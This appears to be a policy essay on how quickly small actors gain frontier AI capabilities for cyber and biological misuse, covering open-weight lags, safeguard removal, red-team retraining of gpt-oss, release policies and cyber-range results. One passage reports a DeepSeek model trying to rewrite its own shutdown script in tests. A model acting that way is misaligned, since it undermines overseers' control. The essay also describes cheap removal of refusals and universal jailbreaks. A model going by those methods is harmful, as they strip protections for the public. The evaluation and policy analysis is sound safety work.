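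Searching for a weakness in software is different, because many copies of a model can search at once. The earlier formula for the risk from many independent attackers also applies to these copies. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a weakness, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33 per cent with 40 copies and 95 per cent with 300, so one rented machine is probably enough. If each has a 1 in a million chance, 300 copies have only a 0.03 per cent chance of a success, while 4.8 million have over 99 per cent. Rich actors are therefore likely to find the hardest weaknesses first, but almost anybody with a good model can find the easy ones.

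The formula exaggerates the benefit of running more copies, since copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. A small actor can also make up for a lack of copies by taking longer. Forty copies working for a month do as much as 1,200 working for a day, which is fast enough for an attacker if nobody repairs the weakness in the meantime.

Harms made up of many separate actions need the most copies of a model. Someone who wants to deceive millions of people in individual conversations, or break into thousands of organisations by a different route each time, has to pay to run the model for every conversation or break-in. A ruler who wants AI to replace soldiers and officials would need even more copies, running for years. States and large companies are therefore better placed to cause these harms. A program that spreads by itself is an exception, because it can reach thousands of computers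 without further use of the model that wrote it.

Defenders need many copies too, because they have to check every important system, while an attacker can choose one. If a country has 100,000 such systems and 40 copies need a day to check each one, a defender with 4 million copies could finish in a day. The 40 copies that run on one rented machine would take about 270 years.

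## How long small actors wait for frontier capability

A small actor that relies on published models has to wait until a capability that first appeared in a closed model appears in an open-weight one. Estimates of this lag from 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in method and choice of test.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on some test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

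When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag behind closed models was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. In a hypothetical case, a new open model appears every 90 days and matches the best closed model of 60 days earlier. A capability that closed models gained 60 days before a release reaches open models after 60 days. One gained a day later misses that release and takes 149 days. The average wait is about 105 days, so the lag on release day, which is the shortest wait, understates the typical one.

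Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day in a period, including days between releases, and takes the average. It found that open models lagged closed ones on general capability by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It then applies a generous test, treating an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average would be six months.

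In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The range AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held".

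Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's own estimate of the cyber lag in October as six to seven months. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stewart gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warns that some models' scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month by October, so its lag at release was probably closer to five months.

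### One model with five different lags

Z.ai published an earlier model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. AISI tested it, and so did the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as CAISI (2026) describes. Its score on another Artificial Analysis index appears in a chart by yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
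| Artificial Analysis, general index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | nearly 7 months |

GLM-5.2 was between three and seven months behind the frontier, depending on the test. CAISI's results suggest that it was better at cyber than at other things. Kimi K3.1 Pro was weaker at cyber. On release day it was two months behind on the general index Raschka used, but about five months behind on AISI's cyber ranges, where it matched Claude Mythos 5 from June. We therefore can't say that open models always lag more in cyber than in other areas, or always less.

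The difference between AISI's short tasks and its cyber ranges may matter most for small groups, because a group that wants AI to replace members needs a model that can finish long projects. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the range and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Mozilla, which promotes open models, used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. By that estimate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can.

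Open models lag furthest behind the frontier on private tests, whose questions are not on the internet. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, they were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also finds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks this is probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores. But the eight-to-ten-month figure may overstate the lag. Private testers often use open models through other companies' services, which sometimes run them badly, and OpenAI had access to some of the private questions in one of the benchmarks. Still, private tests are probably the better guide to how a downloaded model would perform for an attacker, because no public benchmark contains his actual problem.

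Easy tests can make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. Harder tests later showed a large gap. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, warns in his newsletter Interconnects that an average score can also completely hide one test on which models differ enormously. An attacker might need only the skill measured by that test.

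All this makes trends hard to judge. The lag has narrowed on AISI's cyber tests since 2025 but has grown on the 17 benchmarks since January 2025. The trend also depends heavily on the starting date. By yaroslavvb's measure, the widest gap on record was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, published a month later, only 130 days behind. In June 2026, Dborin used a chart of this kind to make the prediction in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

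### Unreleased models, copying and theft

These estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable ones. The true lag is therefore longer, because it includes the time a developer had a capability before outsiders could measure it. That extra time may be short. Google DeepMind, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. But it could be many months if a company keeps a model for its own use.

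The extra time helps only if somebody uses the model for defence. An unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws does not protect a hospital unless the model's developer, or a partner with access, checks the software the hospital runs.

Distillation can shorten the lag. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of that model's ability without repeating the research behind it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The article cites as support K3's cyber results, which were much weaker than those of leading American models. Distillation would plausibly produce this weakness, because closed models refuse many requests about hacking, which leaves the copier without those answers to train on. But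 the results are not proof, since a company that had focused less on cyber would have got similar ones.

Distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, can't begin until the copier can use that stronger model. A company that withholds a model therefore delays the copies too. Small actors would rarely do the copying themselves, because training a large model on the answers still takes a lot of compute. They benefit when a company makes a copy and publishes it.

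Theft of a closed model's weights could eliminate the wait. The thief would have the model without the developer's filters, perhaps before its public release. Lag estimates don't account for theft because they cover only models whose developers chose to publish them. Whether a theft helps small actors depends on who steals the weights. A government would have good reason to keep a stolen leading model secret, while a criminal might sell copies or post the weights online.

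AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a determined attacker might find them slightly better than its results suggest. Open models may also be cheaper when they arrive. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither open model got as far as Opus 4.6. Every forecast based on past lags assumes that companies such as DeepSeek will keep publishing their best models.

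### The lag in biology

None of these figures is for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. General capability is the nearest substitute. On Epoch AI's general index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Each score's uncertainty is much larger than the gap between them, so the two models are about equally capable. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, so an open equivalent took at most about eight months to appear.

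GPT-5 was among the newest models in the Active Site laboratory trial, which ran them without filters. The trial is now a reasonable guide to how much a free, downloadable model could help a novice, provided that open models have kept up in biology as well as they have in general. They may not have, since a model can do well on average and still be weak in one subject.

Many specialised biological tools are fully open source, so small actors can download them as soon as anyone else can.

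### The adaptation buffer

If small actors will get each capability within months, a government can try to prevent that or prepare for it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for preparing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to people who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely.

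Toner's argument starts from the access effect, the falling cost of any fixed level of capability. A government can find out who is building the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with huge data centres. But to stop a novice from using AI to attack the power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability that more and more people can reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains tiny amounts of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

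Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI's term is preparation time, by which it means a period when defenders have a capability in closed models that attackers cannot yet get without safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society needs to adapt to advanced AI as well as modify what AI systems can do. Toner's buffer can be longer than the lag, because it starts when people can clearly foresee a capability:

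buffer = warning before a closed model has the capability + lag

If small actors get a capability six months after it reaches the frontier, and experts see it coming six months before that, defenders have a year to prepare. Toner would lengthen the warning through better forecasting, including trials of how much models help people with biological weapons, and the lag through limited measures to delay open releases. She objects only to treating restriction as a permanent solution.

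On this view, the smallest capable actor gets smaller at a predictable pace. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, individuals and cells will have the same help some months later. How much harm follows depends largely on what defenders do in the meantime. But this timing applies only to help from AI, not to access to laboratories or materials.

Cyber defence is the clearest test of the idea so far. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave some organisations early access. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before an open model with similar abilities arrived about five months later. The figure comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that limited release works, and it counts vulnerabilities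 found, many of which were not yet fixed.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions whether the buffer was needed. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight from April. GLM-5.3 had been freely available for over a month, and he saw little public sign of change. By the end of October, after a wave of critical software flaws came to light, he still largely held this view, though nervously. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

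Lambert is right that some people expected an immediate disaster that did not happen. But GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent five months using a better model to look for flaws. Its modest effect might mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the preparation worked. We can't tell which from a month or two of news about GLM-5.3, because we don't know what would have happened without the preparation.

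### Whether defences can be ready in months

A buffer is long enough only if the defence is ready before the buffer ends. Otherwise society is exposed from then until the defence is ready. The table assumes that defenders start work on the day a closed model first shows the capability.

| Time the defence takes | Time exposed with a 4-month lag | Time exposed with a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | none |
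| 1 year | 8 months | 2 months |
| 5 years | 56 months | 50 months |

Whether the true lag is four months or ten matters a great deal for a defence that takes a year, but very little for one that takes five. In the five-year case, starting the defence earlier would help much more than delaying the open model.

Toner offers her suggested defences as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field, and they vary enormously in how long they take. A government could probably stockpile masks within a year if factories had spare capacity. Checks on DNA orders need rules that suppliers follow, and politicians can reverse those rules. Toner gives the example of the rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast,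 and their developers could draw on years of work on related viruses. Scientists have been trying for decades to make a universal flu vaccine, another of her suggestions.

Some harms have no defence that could be ready in months, and Toner does not claim otherwise. She says the buffer may be too short, or that companies running critical infrastructure may find it extremely hard to change their security practices. She also worries that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer for the new ability, since attackers would already have the weights.

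Slow defences are less of a problem if they work against many threats. Masks, systems for detecting outbreaks and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would help against natural diseases too, so governments can start on them without knowing which model will be dangerous, or when. In 2025 Toner thought it was already time to start on defences for biology, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats. The Active Site trial that summer suggests that her warning may have been early, but an early warning does little harm if the defences are worth having anyway.

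A late government response is more dangerous than an early one, and waiting for good evidence can make a response late. The results of the Active Site trial came out in February 2026, about six months after GPT-5's release, and by April an open model had matched GPT-5 on general capability. If the trial had found a large effect, a government that waited for the results would have had about two months left to act.

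Dangerous capabilities may also arrive faster than defenders can deal with them. If a new one appears every six months and each takes a year to defend against, defenders are always working on two at once. Toner says she does not like our chances if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

The buffer does not protect against the people who own the strongest models. A head of government or company who wanted to use AI to seize power would not have to wait for anyone to publish a model, and might have one before the public knew it existed. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people who get a given capability after the leading developers do, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

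A buffer would also not be enough against the worst of what Bostrom calls black balls, a weapon that is easy to make and has no affordable defence. A lag of four or ten months would only postpone the harm, and governments would have only the indefinite restrictions that Toner expects to fail.

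## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights, and who decides on release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's safeguards do little to stop anyone who wants to remove them. A small actor could download the model, remove the safeguards and get dangerous help from it. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which anyone can reliably limit who uses the model, and so far developers have mostly made that decision themselves.

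### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or rely on the monitoring, bans and filters of a hosted service. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people can also change the model and pass it on without the developer knowing.

People who download a model's weights do not get the provider's filters, which can make a large difference to how the model behaves. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Concordia AI, which evaluates AI safety, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them. The test measured whether the model resisted control, not whether a person could misuse it.

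Removing the refusals trained into a model can be very cheap. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models, reports that researchers cut a large open model's refusal rate to about 1 per cent for less than $200. Two of the 27 models, whose safety training had been deliberately removed, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests. Removal is harder with bigger models and sometimes reduces the model's performance. But people have removed the refusals from large open models within days of publication, and no major developer has publicly shown that its newest open model would resist this.

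Some open models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. The non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cyber-attack tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

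Open models that nobody has tampered with are not always less safe than closed ones. Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude were the two safest in Tech Against Terrorism's test. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's refusals on many subjects, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once.

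A model's size gives less protection than it seems to. Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer, but one criminal business with suitable machines could run a copy stripped of its safeguards and sell access to thousands of people who have neither the hardware nor the skill to do this themselves.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Developers usually test a model in the form they are about to publish. The technical report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, describes 88 safety tasks for chatbots and 311 tasks for agents, some of them openly malicious. Such tests are useful for judging how a model responds to ordinary users. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker will modify the model before using it.

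Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and his colleagues at the company retrained a private copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could collect specialist data but could not train such a model from scratch. On the ladder of actors, this is a well-funded group. The researchers also used OpenAI's best training methods, which such a group would probably lack.

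OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second is whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

The retrained model refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its safety advisory group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish.

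The retrained model scored below o3 on every cyber test. Neither model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon, so extra training in hacking made little difference.

### How far the result reaches

Tests like OpenAI's can prove that a model is too dangerous to publish, but a good result does not prove that it is safe. Zhang quotes what David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons about current tests in February 2026: "They cannot show that it is safe." If OpenAI's researchers had made gpt-oss dangerous, an attacker might have done so too. Their failure shows only that one very capable team could not do it with the data and tools it had.

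Wallace and colleagues list several ways someone might get better results than they did. Their training data was fairly small, their software for turning the model into an agent was simple, and they did not try to teach the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. Most of their tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

How much these gaps matter depends on the attacker. A small group is unlikely to beat OpenAI at retraining OpenAI's own model, so the result is fairly reassuring about small actors. A major power might do better, but it could also train its own model. Zhang wants developers to specify in advance which attacker they are testing for, in terms of technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Time is especially important for open weights, because an attacker can keep a copy indefinitely.

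Later tools could make gpt-oss more dangerous than it was in 2025, but this matters less because attackers will have newer models by then. In December 2026, they would do better with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new tool would do the most harm if it appeared while the model it improved was still the best available for download. A developer therefore has to allow for perhaps only a year of better tools.

The reassurance also applies only to gpt-oss. In July 2025, a month before releasing it, OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at the same pace. A developer repeating their test today would start from a much stronger model, and might succeed in making it dangerous where the attempt with gpt-oss failed.

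### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Retraining can easily undo a model's refusals because the knowledge they were meant to withhold is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out by filtering texts related to biological threats from the training data, then training several models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about one document in twelve. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training did, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

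The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning it over 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusted the weights slightly. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no biology in them quickly undid one of the best of those defences but did not weaken the effect of the filtering.

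This is a big improvement on a very low starting point. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $160 at Dugan's rental price for newer chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who could do this much could continue for longer at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the real obstacle. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 making the harmless substitute used in the attack and its test questions, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering protects mainly against novices, because the experts who could assemble such material need the model's help least.

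An attacker can also supply the missing information while using the model. When the researchers included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second defence, which disrupts the way a model processes dangerous subjects, prevented this. No combination of defences, however, withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model, so the model adds little. Their argument is fair for facts but weaker for explanations, because a novice may find a scientific paper and still need help to understand it.

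All this evidence comes from small models. The filtered and unfiltered models each had 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. Even the unfiltered one got only about half of the questions right on a test where guessing would get a quarter. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. OpenAI had tried milder filtering with gpt-oss, training it on only about half of the usual amount of several biological datasets. It did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount, so partial removal seems to achieve little.

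Filtering out knowledge of dangerous viruses also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking ability is probably hard to filter out too. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill and the ability, which gpt-oss lacked, to keep working through long tasks, and no developer would want to leave those out.

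### Why developers publish anyway

O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study them, and much other safety research requires access to the weights. With that access, outsiders can look for flaws that a developer has missed, or try to work out how a model stores information. With a closed model, they can do only what the developer permits.

Open models also let people keep control of their data. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company, perhaps in another country. Small states that could never train a leading model can run one under their own laws.

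Competition affects both companies' and countries' decisions about releasing weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, a Chinese technology company that had kept its models closed, began publishing some of its best ones. The report calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market. Wider access also reduces the risk of the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

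The argument about defence is more evenly balanced. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Open models help defenders, particularly those whom Anthropic or OpenAI would not have chosen for early access. But defenders need staff to use the models, and many hospitals and local councils lack such staff.

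Some of these benefits don't depend on publishing the newest model immediately. Most researchers, and hospitals that summarise patients' notes, would lose little if open models were six months older, but a start-up that competes with OpenAI would lose a lot. The benefits of openness are therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against delaying the few models that are dangerous in a particular field.

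### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that accepts much of this reasoning. The company remains committed to open weights, which it says help research, economic innovation, transparency and society's defences. But it now decides separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights.

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyber attack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek ranks the model separately in each area. Separate rankings are sensible because a model that is mediocre on average may still be the most dangerous one available in biology. Each ranking is relative to the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, so it can change as new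 models are released.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
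| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as security, law, products and management, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It can invite outside experts, but most of the people deciding on a release will work for the company that wants to make it. DeepSeek does require its testing teams to be independent of its release teams.

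DeepSeek also promises to test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is better than testing only what the service's customers see. But unless DeepSeek also retrains the model, the test is easier to pass than OpenAI's, because the trained refusals are still in the weights. A model that refused every dangerous question would look safe, although an attacker could soon make it answer.

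The red lines matter more than the tiers, and they are vague. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to check whether the company has kept its promise. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit.

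### A rule that loosens when rivals publish

DeepSeek assigns a model's tier by comparing it with other models, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. Suppose, using invented scores, that on a test of dangerous biology the strongest open model scores 60 and the leading closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment.

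The same thing happens at the top of the scale. A DeepSeek model that scores 82 is in L3 while the leading closed model scores 80. If the leading closed model improves to 90, the DeepSeek model falls to L2. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so this could happen soon.

Comparing a new model with those already released makes sense because attackers who can download a model that scores 70 gain little from one that scores 65. OpenAI used a similar argument when it asked whether gpt-oss would advance the frontier of open models. But the new model could still help some attackers if it were cheaper to run, fitted on a smaller machine or had weaker refusals.

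Wallace and colleagues warn of a bigger problem, which is that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one made much difference. If a score of 80 is dangerous and the strongest open model scores 60, ten releases that each add two points will reach 80, and each developer can truthfully say that it barely advanced the frontier. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing open models. OpenAI's High threshold was such a limit, at least on paper. DeepSeek's red lines should also serve as one in L2 and L3, where any model that raised the open frontier would fall.

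The gap is in L1. If a less careful company publishes a model that is past DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek may publish any weaker model under its own tiers after an ordinary assessment, even one that is also past those lines. The least careful developer could therefore set the standard for the others. Several companies could publish such a model, since *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek could close the gap by applying its red lines to every tier, though this would not stop its rivals from publishing models past those lines.

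### What governments can still control

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has set a general limit on how capable a published model may be. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that nobody has settled when to do it.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told American agencies to set up a voluntary review of leading models before release. It also asked for a classified test of which models have strong enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". The Next Web reports that the review does not seem to cover open models so far. If so, it leaves out the models that the government could not restrict after release. China's rules mostly concern political content and social stability, according to Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford.

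Testing a model does not give a government the power to stop its release. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes produced *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but neither could order Moonshot to wait. The assessment found that K3 trailed the leading closed models at cyber attack but that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

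The American government has much more power over closed models from American companies. Khawam describes how, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched both models off for all customers. The order would have achieved nothing if the weights had already been public. It also gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer open models, which Washington cannot switch off.

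Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Access to chips and other American technology is an obvious candidate, but restricting it has had mixed results. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. The restrictions may have slowed Zhipu down, but it still produced GLM-5.3, the open model that led Epoch AI's cyber ranking in October.

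In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. The order may protect government data, but it does not affect what a terrorist can download. It is unclear whether it covers models that other companies have built with DeepSeek's help, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

China could do more, because its companies publish most of the strongest open models. In October its commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert thought people had overreacted, since open-source technology would get automatic approval. Some specialists think the real aim is to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese start-ups. But if the proposal became law, the government would have an approval procedure that it could later make stricter.

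Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much that would delay small actors. Without the Chinese models, the lag on 3 December would have been about 84 days longer, because the best American open model was that much further behind. The increase might have been larger, because some American developers rely on Chinese models in their own training. An extra three months would help mainly with defences that can be put in place quickly, such as repairs to widely used software.

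Once a model's weights are public, governments can still regulate the companies that run it for other people. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends giving these companies safety obligations, and asking developers to test how well a model's refusals resist removal before they publish it. Rules for hosting companies could work for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few individuals can run without renting machines. They would not reach the smaller models that already run on a home gaming computer.

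## What cyber attack shows about small attackers and strong defenders

If AI lets a few people do what once took a large organisation, the effect should appear first in cyberattacks. Every stage of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so a model can do the work itself, whereas someone who gets advice on biology from a downloaded model still has to do the laboratory work. It is also often clear within seconds whether a step in a cyberattack worked, and the attacker usually loses little if it fails.

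Cybersecurity is also the best test of whether strong defenders can stay ahead of small attackers. Since April 2026, AI companies have given selected defenders their strongest models months before attackers could download anything similar, and some of the results are now known.

### Attacks on simulated networks

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range that imitates a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models.

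With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 10 per cent, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders.

K3 did worse on a test of writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. It never achieved the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. K3 could sometimes get through a network with planted weaknesses, but it was much less able to exploit a flaw in well-built software.

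By December, frontier models could break into a much better defended range. The British institute had spent five months building this range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, had reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

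The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had finished even The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. So a model's complete failure on a cyber test is poor evidence of how the next model will do.

Small actors can't yet get what AISI tested, because both Astra models are closed and AISI ran them with their safeguards switched off. If open models keep trailing by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, one that can do the same should appear in the first half of 2027. Small actors could then afford to use it if a run cost anything like $168.

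### What the ranges leave out

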